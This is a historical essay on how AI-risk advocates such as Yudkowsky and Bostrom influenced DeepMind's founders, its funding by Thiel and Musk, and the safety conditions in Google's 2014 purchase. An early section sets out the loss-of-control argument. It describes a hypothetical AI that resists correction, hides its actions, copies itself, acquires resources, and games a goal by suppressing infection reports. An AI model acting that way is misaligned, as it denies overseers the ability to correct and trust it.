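# How the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI brought concern about dangerous AI into industry

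## Who was warning about superintelligent machines before 2010

DeepMind and OpenAI are two of the laboratories that developed the AI systems of the 2020s. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others started OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. Both groups wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, and both included people who had said it might be catastrophic. Much of that worry came from a few writers and philosophers who had argued through the 2000s that humans could lose control of a superintelligence, a machine intellect far above the best humans in nearly every field.

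AI risk here means the possibility that very capable AI escapes human control or that someone uses it to seize power, with human extinction as the worst case. The early argument was mostly about loss of control.

### The argument

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat humans at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines. It could design a better successor or rewrite its own code, and the improved version would be even better at making further improvements. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". How fast it would happen is guesswork. A system could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time if each improvement made the next one easier. If improvements became harder instead, the process might take decades or stop, and people could watch it and react.

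A very clever machine is dangerous only if it does things people don't want. This could happen because a computer system works towards the goal its makers gave it, which may differ from the one they had in mind. Suppose a health ministry tells a system to reduce the number of reported infections. It could do this by curing people or by stopping the reports. When a weak system stops the reports, somebody notices and fixes it. A system much more capable than its supervisors might find methods they had never thought to forbid. On this view, intelligence is skill at reaching goals, so a more intelligent system won't necessarily have better ones.

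Engineers normally fix bad designs by trial and error. The argument's most disputed claim is that this method may stop working with superintelligent machines. Switching off or reprogramming a machine would stop it from reaching almost any goal it had, so a system good at planning would have a reason to avoid correction, even without malice or consciousness. It might hide what it was doing, copy itself or acquire money and computers. People might then get only one chance to set the goals properly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most insistent of the early voices, called a machine that reliably served human values "friendly AI". In 2011 his colleagues listed among their main research questions how to build a system that keeps modifying its own source code without changing its overall goal.

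This argument is not a proof, and a reader can reject any step in it. Even Legg, who takes the danger seriously, told TIME in 2023 that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting AI systems to understand human values. That may help less than it seems, since a machine could understand what people want and still pursue something else. Legg put the chance of a solution by 2028 at 70 per cent.

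### A few people and not much money

Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, was about twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. (It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; the "singularity" is the supposed moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours.) The institute was very small for some years. It paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005, and its 2004 tax filing listed a year-end balance of $32,445.76. These figures come from *SIAI* (2011), a study of the filings by a prospective donor who reported being convinced in the end. Income rose once the institute had rich supporters. In 2007 three people gave a total of $323,000, including $125,000 from the technology investor Peter Thiel. In 2009 the institute reported a theft of $118,803, a serious loss for an organisation of its size.

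The best outside account of the institute is from early 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, interviewed its staff. Karnofsky (2011) reported that the institute had four full-time employees, with salaries between $36,000 and $80,000, and spent about $500,000 a year. Thiel had given $250,000 over the previous year. The institute's gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794.

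With that money the institute produced a long series of essays by Yudkowsky on how to reason well, some conference papers and talks (including "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" in 2009), and a programme for visiting students. It also ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference it had started in 2006 with Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. DeepMind's founders went there in 2010 to look for money. The Summit attracted press coverage and by then was making a small surplus.

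Karnofsky agreed that a machine with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted that the institute could do anything about it. He told its staff that experts better qualified to judge than he was mostly seemed to ignore their work, and that he could see little in the way of patents, products or impressive publications. He asked why they didn't win credibility by building something useful and harmless along the way, such as speech recognition software. The staff were wary because their mission was to see friendly AI built before the unfriendly kind, and spreading general knowledge about how to build AGI might work against it. Their position was consistent, but it ruled out the most obvious way to impress AI researchers, which DeepMind's founders would later choose.

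Warnings about superintelligent machines gained a more respectable base in 2005, when Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, at first for three years. James Martin, a writer on technology and a major donor to the university, gave £1.3m between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. In its early period the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, but it published prolifically. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history that acknowledges it is not unbiased, counts 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007.

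Little of that output concerned AI. The institute's first major project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and its staff sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. AI was one of several topics at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke. Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival in 2009, but the AI chapter outgrew the rest and became his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers only in 2011 and 2012. (AI safety researchers work on making AI systems do what people intend and remain open to correction.) The institute later did a great deal to make the dangers of AI an academic subject, but before 2010 it treated them as a worrying side interest.

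The online forum LessWrong grew out of both organisations. In November 2006 the Oxford institute started *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog on rationality and the future. According to Sandberg, the blog led to LessWrong, which the Singularity Institute founded in 2009. The forum's members, most of whom did not work in AI, argued at length about reasoning, ethics and AI. Through LessWrong, the idea that superintelligent machines could be dangerous could reach readers without going through journals or universities. Someone who came across the argument in an Oxford volume, at the Summit and on LessWrong had probably encountered the same few thinkers each time.

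Together, the two organisations had about eight paid staff, not counting Oxford's administrators and the student fellows. Several of the eight spent much of their time on something else.

### What AI researchers made of it

Most AI work in 2009 aimed at a single narrow task, such as ranking search results, filtering spam or planning a delivery route. Even the impressive systems had gaps. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, recalled that researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods assuming somebody else would supply the perception, but nobody had. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman said that Stanley, the robot car of 2005, drove around "blind". Many researchers had also moved away from neural networks, the technique that would drive the next decade's advances. To people who worked with these systems every day, warnings about superintelligence sounded like science fiction,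 which was often where the warnings had come from.

AI researchers did hold one formal discussion of the idea. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he and Selman chaired. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, but not Yudkowsky or Bostrom. After months of email and phone calls, the panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. They chose the place partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

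Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel's members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied the question suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The co-chairs noted that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Selman later said that the warnings came from outside AI and that the panel felt they were alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

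This summary by two chairmen is good evidence of what senior researchers would say among colleagues, but it is not a vote or a survey. Some panellists wanted more work on defining an intelligence explosion and its possible forms, and panellists generally supported research into verifying how complex systems behave. Some thought the study was taking place because non-experts felt an urgency that the experts did not share; the report mentioned a book and a forthcoming film called *The Singularity Is Near*. Outsiders had got the subject onto the agenda, but the panel mostly rebutted their concerns.

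Legg used to bring up AGI and its dangers with job applicants at DeepMind to see how they reacted, because, he told TIME, "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers." He had long estimated a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. According to Legg, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, thought that forecast was pretty crazy until 2023. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), Hassabis was similarly amazed at how long the rest of the world had taken to see something so obvious to him, though he was talking about how powerful AI would become rather than how dangerous.

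### Recognition, builders and advocates

Recognizing AI risk means accepting it as a serious problem, which AI researchers, governments and the public may do at different times. By 2009, researchers had considered the idea and mostly dismissed it. The public knew of it largely as entertainment, and people who had seen a film about killer robots didn't necessarily think anyone should do something about them. The European Union's early grant to Bostrom's institute paid for work on human enhancement, which shows how far governments were from the subject.

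When it closed, the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) wrote that leading AI labs and government agencies were working on topics once studied at the margins of one philosophy department. It is harder to say whether builders or advocates brought this about. Builders, such as Hassabis, Legg, Altman and Musk, are founders and leaders of companies that develop advanced AI who have said that it may be catastrophic. Advocates, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, are people who gave the warning from outside such companies, in institutes, universities, charities or online.

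The people warning about AI overlapped with the people building it. Before Legg co-founded DeepMind, he had accepted a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for his doctoral work. He had also popularised the term AGI with Ben Goertzel, who by 2009 was the institute's director of research. Musk was among the funders of Bostrom's institute, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* (2024). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spent several days around San Francisco Bay looking for a good rebuttal of the Singularity Institute's ideas, found none and became a donor. He later invested early in Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI staff announced in 2021. The Singularity Institute's staff also told Karnofsky that they hoped one day to assemble a team to build friendly AI themselves, at a cost of several million dollars a year.

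More people later moved from online forums into the labs. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao describes how forums for AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do good) encouraged their members to take jobs at the big labs to influence them from within. When a lab's founder persuades a minister with an argument he first read on LessWrong, the founders and the forum's writers can both fairly claim credit.

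Some of the most influential people to raise the concern later fit neither group. Hinton and Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Under a strict reading of the definition, Russell's university post would make him an advocate. But people listened to all three because of their AI research, which gave them an authority that Yudkowsky never had and Hassabis was still earning.

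### People and events, 2008 to 2026

- **2008:** Legg completes his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in Switzerland.
- **2009:** Legg meets Hassabis at University College London. The AAAI panel reports.
- **2010:** Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind.
- **2014:** Google buys DeepMind after negotiations that include safety and ethics conditions. Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
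- **2015:** The Future of Life Institute, a new charity, brings AI researchers and advocates together in Puerto Rico. DeepMind begins talks with Google about becoming semi-independent, under the code name Project Mario. Altman, Musk and others announce OpenAI in December.
- **2016:** Russell founds a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley.
- **2019:** The press reports the existence of the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract between DeepMind and Google about who would control AGI.
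- **2021:** Dario and Daniela Amodei, formerly of OpenAI, announce Anthropic.
- **2023:** Hinton and Bengio change their minds about how soon human-level AI could arrive. Heads of the main labs sign a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the British government hosts an international summit on AI safety.
- **2024:** The Future of Humanity Institute closes in April. Hassabis shares the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in October.
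- **2025:** Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **2026:** The journalist Sebastian Mallaby publishes *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and DeepMind.

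## How DeepMind's founders took up the concern and found investors

Concern about superintelligence came into DeepMind mainly through Shane Legg. He was a New Zealander trained in mathematics who had worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before returning to university in 2003. He finished his doctorate in Switzerland in June 2008, two years before he and his co-founders looked for investors. By then he believed that machines might one day far surpass people, and that hardly anyone was preparing for it.

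### Legg's thesis

Superintelligence was almost a taboo topic among AI researchers. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, set out to show that people could study it scientifically, even if only in theory for the time being. He started from AIXI, a theoretical agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised in the late 1990s. AIXI takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats. At each turn it considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that AIXI would eventually learn to behave optimally in any environment where a general agent can. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need infinite computing power.

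Legg then used the theory to define intelligence. His measure adds up how much reward an agent can earn across all computable environments, with the simplest ones counting most. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent does anything good to earn its reward, so a machine could score extremely highly and still do terrible things, as Yudkowsky feared. Legg made this point in the last paragraph of his thesis, writing that "power amplifies intention".

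Legg discussed the danger in about two pages at the very end, where he asked whether building intelligent machines was a good idea. He argued that nobody could be sure that all the methods he had just reviewed, such as simulating a brain or evolving programs, would fail, though he didn't claim that any would work. He roughly estimated the brain's capacity at 10^16 operations a second, about ten times that of the fastest supercomputer of 2008, and expected computers to reach that speed within a few years. If the estimate was a hundred times too low, it would take ten years.

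Legg was certain that once somebody had demonstrated real general intelligence in a machine, a much larger and more powerful machine would soon follow. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would then begin, and it might bring great wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". Legg wanted work on the problem to start early because ethical thinking is slow. He pointed out that people argued for centuries about racial and sexual equality, and that some still don't accept it. He did not suggest that anyone stop building such machines, and he thought careful preparation might bring an age of prosperity.

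Legg also described the Singularity Institute as perhaps the premier organisation devoted to safe and beneficial AI. He listed speakers from its 2007 conference, including Peter Thiel, to show that serious people were taking an interest. He also acknowledged the institute's weakness, which was that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal.

The institute gave Legg little material help. It awarded him its prize only after he had finished his doctorate, according to Upcoming (2009), an events website that listed one of his talks. The Swiss National Science Foundation had paid for the research and then gave him a postdoctoral grant. Legg remarked in his acknowledgements that many funding agencies wouldn't support such speculative research. The institute's intellectual influence on him is harder to measure. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship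 With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring a DeepMind co-founder, presumably Legg. But Legg's mathematics came from Hutter, whose work the institute had put on its core reading list, so ideas were moving in both directions.

### What Legg said once he was a builder

In 2011 Alexander Kruel began a series of interviews about AI risk on LessWrong, and Legg answered his questions in writing. Kruel introduced him as an AI researcher and mentioned the thesis and the prize, but not DeepMind, which was a few months old and not seeking attention.

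Legg, whose company was trying to build human-level AI, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018 and a 90 per cent chance by 2050. When Kruel asked about human extinction as a result of badly designed AI, Legg said that much depended on the definitions. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

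Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they tried to solve AGI. Yudkowsky thought they should. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, since researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was, let alone how a human-level system would work. He thought abstract analysis of AGI's safety would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. One reader of the interview objected that understanding AGI is different from trying to build it. Researchers could study a range of possible designs, verify that the range was safe, and only then explore within it.

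Much of the later quarrel between builders and advocates is over the question raised in that exchange. If Legg was right, people who worried about AGI had good reason to work on it, but if his critic was right, they should have spent longer on theory first. Legg had a point that theorists in 2011 had very little to analyse. However, a builder can make the same argument at every stage, because nobody yet understands the next system.

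Legg was also uneasy about publicity. He told Kruel that awareness of the risk was too low, but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might be panicking in secret and starting an arms race. He didn't think money was the main obstacle to the serious study of AI risk, which he said would stay on the fringe until people started to believe that human-level AI could arrive within their lifetimes. Legg didn't say so, but it follows that a company that made AI visibly better might do more to spread the concern than another decade of essays, and might also start the arms race.

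Kruel's last question was about milestones. Legg answered that human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceived and carry its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind soon began training programs on old Atari video games.

### Hassabis and Suleyman

Demis Hassabis wanted to build clever machines long before he met Legg. At 13 he was the second-best chess player in the world for his age, and he took a job programming video games while still a teenager. In 1997, aged about 20, he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day write a program to beat the best human player of Go. He ran his own games studio, Elixir, from 1998 until he closed it in 2005, and then began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the Economist's magazine *1843*, Hodson quotes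 a friend from Cambridge who thought that Hassabis had planned all this by the age of 20 as preparation for AI.

Around the middle of his doctorate, Hassabis read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy genius who has to save the human race. According to Sebastian Mallaby, as summarised by tianpan.co (2026), Hassabis felt that somebody had finally written a book about him.

Legg arrived at the same university for a postdoctoral post in its Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, and in 2009 the two men bonded over a lecture Legg gave. Its subject was probably close to that of a public talk he gave at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October that year, according to Lecture List. Upcoming's notice for the Birkbeck talk said that Legg would define intelligence and explain AIXI. He would then discuss whether AI researchers could learn anything from the brain, a question in Hassabis's own field, and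 finally whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. If the lecture Hassabis heard was similar, it covered both the ambition to build such a machine and the danger of doing so.

It is hard to say how much the danger worried Hassabis in 2009. Mallaby writes that he was never one of the Singularity crowd but shared their assumption that a single project, well ahead of any rival, had the best chance of making AI safe. Hassabis pictured a group of elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that he told his staff DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Journalists put most of these accounts together years later. The first clear warning they report him giving was at a lunch with Elon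 Musk in 2012.

Mustafa Suleyman started from a concern for social justice. He had known Hassabis since their school days, when Hassabis told him that the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems. Suleyman's mother was a nurse in the National Health Service, and in 2016 he set up DeepMind's health division to build a program that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, a long response to Mallaby's book, Legg talked about radical life extension and Hassabis dreamed of solving protein folding, while Suleyman talked to nurses and found that they needed better pagers. The reviewer adds that Suleyman never really believed in the singularity.

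Metz and colleagues write that all three men wholeheartedly believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. This probably oversimplifies their motives. It fits Legg well and Hassabis fairly well, but Suleyman gave a more ordinary explanation. He told the newspaper that he saw no contradiction between building a technology and worrying about it, because it would bring huge benefits and the aim was to "mitigate the downsides". People in medicine or aviation could say the same of their work, but the argument is much less comfortable for someone who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everybody.

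### The Singularity Summit, August 2010

The founders needed an investor who would pay for years of research into something most people considered a dead end. Thiel was an obvious candidate because he had made a fortune at PayPal and already supported the Singularity Institute and its Summit.

Hassabis spoke at the Summit in August 2010. His title was "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", and Hodson describes him stalling for a moment before he said the last word. Hassabis said that some researchers had tried to write by hand all the rules a thinking machine would need, but the brain was too subtle for that. Others were trying to copy the brain's wiring, which he compared to working out how Microsoft Excel functions by examining a computer's transistors. He proposed to borrow the brain's general methods instead. Recent studies suggested, for example, that the brain replays experiences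 during sleep and draws general principles from them. DeepMind's game-playing programs later learned in a similar way, by going over their own past experience.

The first slide of Hassabis's lecture had a blue swirl and the name DeepMind in the corner. This was the company's first public appearance, and it did not officially exist until 15 November. Hodson calls the lecture an alibi, because Hassabis mainly wanted a minute with Thiel.

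After Yudkowsky made the introduction, Hassabis went to a cocktail party at Thiel's town house in San Francisco, where he saw a chessboard in the living room. He knew that Thiel loved chess and had prepared a remark to get his interest. He told Thiel that players give the bishop and the knight the same value, but the best players understand the particular strengths of each. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) credits the story to the New York Times. The founders then made their pitch, and Thiel and his venture capital firm soon agreed to invest £1.4m (about $2.25m). DeepMind's first funding came to £2m in all, about 70 per cent of it through Yudkowsky's introduction.

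The main accounts agree on that outline but differ on who helped Hassabis meet Thiel. Hodson's 2019 account of the Summit doesn't mention Yudkowsky. Metz and colleagues write that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. In Mallaby's version, as Millicosm retells it, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both of them to Thiel. Legg's part is easy to believe, since he had been in touch with the Singularity Institute for at least two years and had praised it in print.

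The accounts also differ in a smaller way about Hassabis's preparations. Hodson reports that he spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit, while Hassabis told the New York Times that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting with Thiel. Both may be true, but Hodson's account emphasizes an outsider's difficulty getting in, while Hassabis's emphasizes planning ahead.

The difference in sources may explain some of this. Hassabis turned down Hodson's requests for an interview, and Hodson relied on 25 other people, most of them anonymous. The New York Times spoke to more than 80 people, and it quotes Hassabis directly on the party. Mallaby had more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The later accounts are therefore better informed about what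 Hassabis was thinking and also more dependent on how he remembers it. The chess story is his own, told thirteen years afterwards. Yudkowsky's introduction is on firmer ground, because Hagey also reports it and Hassabis had no obvious reason to invent a debt to him. (Sam Altman of OpenAI later gave Yudkowsky public credit for helping DeepMind to get funded.)

### Why Thiel, Tallinn and Musk invested

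At the 2009 Summit, Thiel said he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the Singularity taking too long to come, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. DeepMind promised to bring the Singularity sooner, so his investment may not have been insurance against a catastrophe, though his donations to the Singularity Institute could make it look that way.

Hagey writes that Yudkowsky profoundly influenced Thiel's early investments in AI. Yudkowsky at first wanted to accelerate the singularity and only later came to expect disaster, so Thiel could have taken up his early enthusiasm without much of the later warning.

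Ordinary venture-capital motives also played a part. In an interview that Shortform (2026) summarises, Mallaby says that Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, championed the investment. Mallaby uses the deal to illustrate a theory that the greatest returns come from improbable bets that other people won't make. By late 2012, he writes, Thiel did not want to invest more in DeepMind, because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. An investor mainly concerned with keeping AI safe would have had more reason to stay as interest in the field grew. Hodson puts the return for early investors such as Thiel at 5,000 per cent when Google bought the company in January 2014.

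Jaan Tallinn's reasons for investing in DeepMind were closer to the Singularity Institute's. He invested out of the same concern about dangerous AI that had made him a donor to the institute. His money came from Skype, the internet telephone company, whose founders sold their shares to eBay in September 2005, according to a conversation published by Edge.

Tallinn took no part in DeepMind's first round of fundraising, and he has corrected people who described him and Thiel as the company's original backers. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, worth about $6m at the $600m that Hodson gives as Google's price. A stake that small didn't allow him to stop a sale or decide what the researchers worked on, so any influence he had must have come from argument and personal acquaintance.

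Musk met Hassabis in 2012 at a conference organised by Thiel's investment fund, which had also invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Hassabis arranged a tour of the SpaceX factory. Over lunch in the canteen, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars so that humanity would survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Metz and colleagues report that Musk was speechless, because this danger hadn't occurred to him.

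Isaacson (2023) tells nearly the same story in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk. When Musk listed world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation as his reasons for going to Mars, Hassabis told him to add AI, and Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He promptly put $5m into DeepMind, which Isaacson describes "as a way to monitor what it was doing". Metz and colleagues write that he wanted to be closer to the creation of the technology. Musk may well have wanted both to watch a dangerous project and to get near an exciting one. He felt strongly enough to break an informal rule against investing in companies that he didn't run.

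Hassabis's concern seems to have been sincere, although he was raising money at the time and had a gift for finding what interested rich men, having used chess to win over Thiel and then Mars to appeal to Musk. Telling a possible investor that one's own field may exterminate humanity would be an odd sales pitch. Hassabis and his co-founders also later turned down a bigger personal payout from Facebook because it wouldn't accept their safety conditions.

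Until then, advocates had passed the warning to people building AI. In a single conversation at the SpaceX canteen, Hassabis, who was building it himself, passed the warning to Musk, one of the most influential businessmen in the world. Musk had friends in Thiel's circle and would probably have come across the argument before long anyway, but he might not have taken it so seriously from someone who had never built anything.

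### What DeepMind owed to the advocates

The advocates gave DeepMind's founders some of their ideas, a chance to speak at the Summit and an introduction to Thiel. The Summit was probably the hardest of these to replace. Legg had learned his mathematics from Hutter, and Hassabis was determined enough to have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's introduction. But no other conference brought people who wanted to build AGI together with a billionaire who wanted to see it built. Millicosm thinks London's venture capitalists would have been no help. Without the Summit, the founders might still have found the money, though probably later or on worse terms.

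This was awkward for the Singularity Institute. Its staff were wary of spreading knowledge about how to build AGI, but their conference had just helped launch a company whose purpose was to build it.

The investors who were most worried also got little control in return. The largest early investment came from Thiel's side, and Thiel wanted AGI to arrive sooner. Tallinn held about 1 per cent, and Musk's stake was also small. Musk came to regret one effect of his involvement. A few weeks after the lunch at SpaceX, he described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, who ran Google.

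## The safety and ethics conditions in Google's purchase of DeepMind

Page needed little persuading that AI was worth buying. His father, Carl, had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and early in his own career Page said he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Millicosm, drawing on Mallaby, thinks Musk's bragging about his stake in DeepMind may have helped prompt Google's offer. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. By the time the sale became public on 26 January 2014, Google had made some unusual promises about what it would do with DeepMind's technology.

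### Why DeepMind sold

DeepMind could have stayed independent for a while. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched out a plan to fund research by designing games. In Mallaby's less optimistic account, as Millicosm summarises it, the company had run into uncomfortable funding constraints, Thiel had stopped investing, and Hassabis disliked the time and effort that fundraising took. Both accounts can be right if DeepMind had enough money to keep going but not enough to build AGI. Having run Elixir, Hassabis presumably also knew how much attention another games business would need.

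DeepMind's later accounts show that in 2017 it spent £200m on staff alone, a hundred times its first funding round, and lost £282m even after billing other companies in Google's group £54m for its services. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), citing Mallaby, says Hassabis understood when he sold DeepMind that the AI race would go to whoever could afford to stay in it. Millicosm points out that OpenAI and Anthropic managed, with difficulty, to raise enough money as independent companies. But they did so years later, when investors had seen far more of what AI could do.

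Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but he had other bidders to use as leverage in negotiations. Facebook offered more money. According to Mallaby, Hassabis turned down Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, after talking to him because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. This fits with Facebook's refusal of the safety conditions, since someone who saw AI as one promising product among several would have had little reason to give up control over it.

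Musk also tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity. This must have been in the last weeks before the sale to Google. The founders refused, and Musk was still bitter a year later. Mallaby says little about their reasons, and other accounts conflict over whether Musk or Google offered them more autonomy. Millicosm thinks they chose Google mainly for computing power. Google could credibly promise enough of it, while Musk would have had to raise the money, probably without Thiel.

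Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, but according to Mallaby he was bluffing. If so, the founders might have sold without one. Google couldn't be sure of that, however, and it had a rival bidder. It also gave up almost nothing in 2014 by agreeing to a board that would take charge of AGI "whenever it may be created", since most AI researchers then thought the subject was remote. Page considered it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, so he probably accepted the board to get the company, not because Hassabis had convinced him of the danger.

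The price is still uncertain. Google confirmed the purchase to Re/code, a technology news site, but wouldn't say what it had paid. Re/code's sources put the price at $400m and said that Page had led the deal himself, according to the extract in Payne's *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (2014). The Information, a subscription news site, reported more than $500m. Later accounts give $600m or $650m, and the Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017) gives £400m, or about $660m at the exchange rate of the time. Someone may have confused pounds with dollars early on. DeepMind had about 75 employees and a one-page website, according to Slashdot's *Google Buys UK AI Startup Deep Mind*. Google therefore paid between $5m and $9m per employee, which suggests how badly it wanted them and why they could ask for conditions as well as money.

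### What Google promised

The ethics board is the best documented of the conditions. On the day the sale became public, Amir Efrati of The Information reported that Google had agreed to set up the board to prevent abuse of the technology. He cited two unnamed people familiar with the deal. The Huffington Post confirmed the story within days, according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* (2014). The founders later acknowledged the board themselves. 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* relayed the news of the board from MIT Technology Review's profile of Hassabis in late 2014.

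There is little doubt that Google promised the board. But Hassabis was still setting it up many months after he sold the company, when DeepMind had less bargaining power than before the sale. The founders later got the board, on terms that outsiders couldn't check.

Google also promised not to allow military use of DeepMind's work, but published accounts differ on what else the promise covered. In 2015, *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amir Mizroch, described a bar on using DeepMind's AI work for "military or intelligence purposes". In 2025, TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* described a pledge, secured by Hassabis, against "military or weapons purposes". A program that searches intercepted phone calls for suspicious conversations is intelligence work but not a weapon, so Mizroch's version would forbid it and TIME's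 might not. Outsiders don't have the text of the promise, so they can't tell which account is closer to it.

The evidence for DeepMind's independence in its daily work is weaker. Hodson writes that Hassabis always insisted on staying in London, and that under the deal DeepMind would operate as a separate entity, using Google's cash and computers without losing control. DeepMind did stay in London, and in 2019 Hodson found that Google had so far not interfered much. But he quotes no clause on either point, and these may have been understandings between Hassabis and Page, which would offer less protection once somebody else ran Google. One early report also suggested less independence. Within days of the sale, a Re/code headline preserved in Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* described DeepMind as working directly with Google's search team.

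### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

The most ambitious promise became public only in 2019, when Hodson reported that DeepMind and Google had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London, put DeepMind's "core AGI technology" under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board. It was part of a wider arrangement to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property.

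Hodson's only source for the contract's existence and legal force was an anonymous person familiar with the transaction. A second anonymous source, close to both companies, told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". DeepMind would probably have denied the story if it were false, but the lack of a denial is only weak confirmation.

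Other outlets repeated Hodson's story without adding evidence, and some exaggerated it slightly. Hodson had written that the Agreement gave the board control, but 9to5Google wrote of "sole control". Futurism said that Hassabis and his original team controlled the board, although Hodson had reported only that the founders had seats on it. All three articles relied on Hodson's sources, so they are not independent confirmations of the Agreement.

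Some indirect evidence suggests that the board existed to deal with AGI. According to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, Suleyman told Wired UK in 2017 that DeepMind's internal ethics board focused on questions about AGI, which he put 10 to 30 years away. He didn't describe the board's powers, which could have been slight, because companies use the term "ethics board" for very different bodies. Schuett, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, defines one as any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. His examples include Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram are binding, and a Microsoft committee that only advises the company's leaders. If Hodson's source was right, DeepMind's board had more power than either, at least on paper, since it would control the company's most valuable technology.

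The board's ability to use that power would have depended first on its membership. Three founders would be a majority on a board of five but a minority on a board of seven, and nobody has published the number of seats or who appoints people to them. The public record also doesn't show whether a founder who leaves the company keeps his seat. If he does, he could go on controlling Google's AGI while working for a rival, but if he loses it with his job, Google could remove him from the board by dismissing him.

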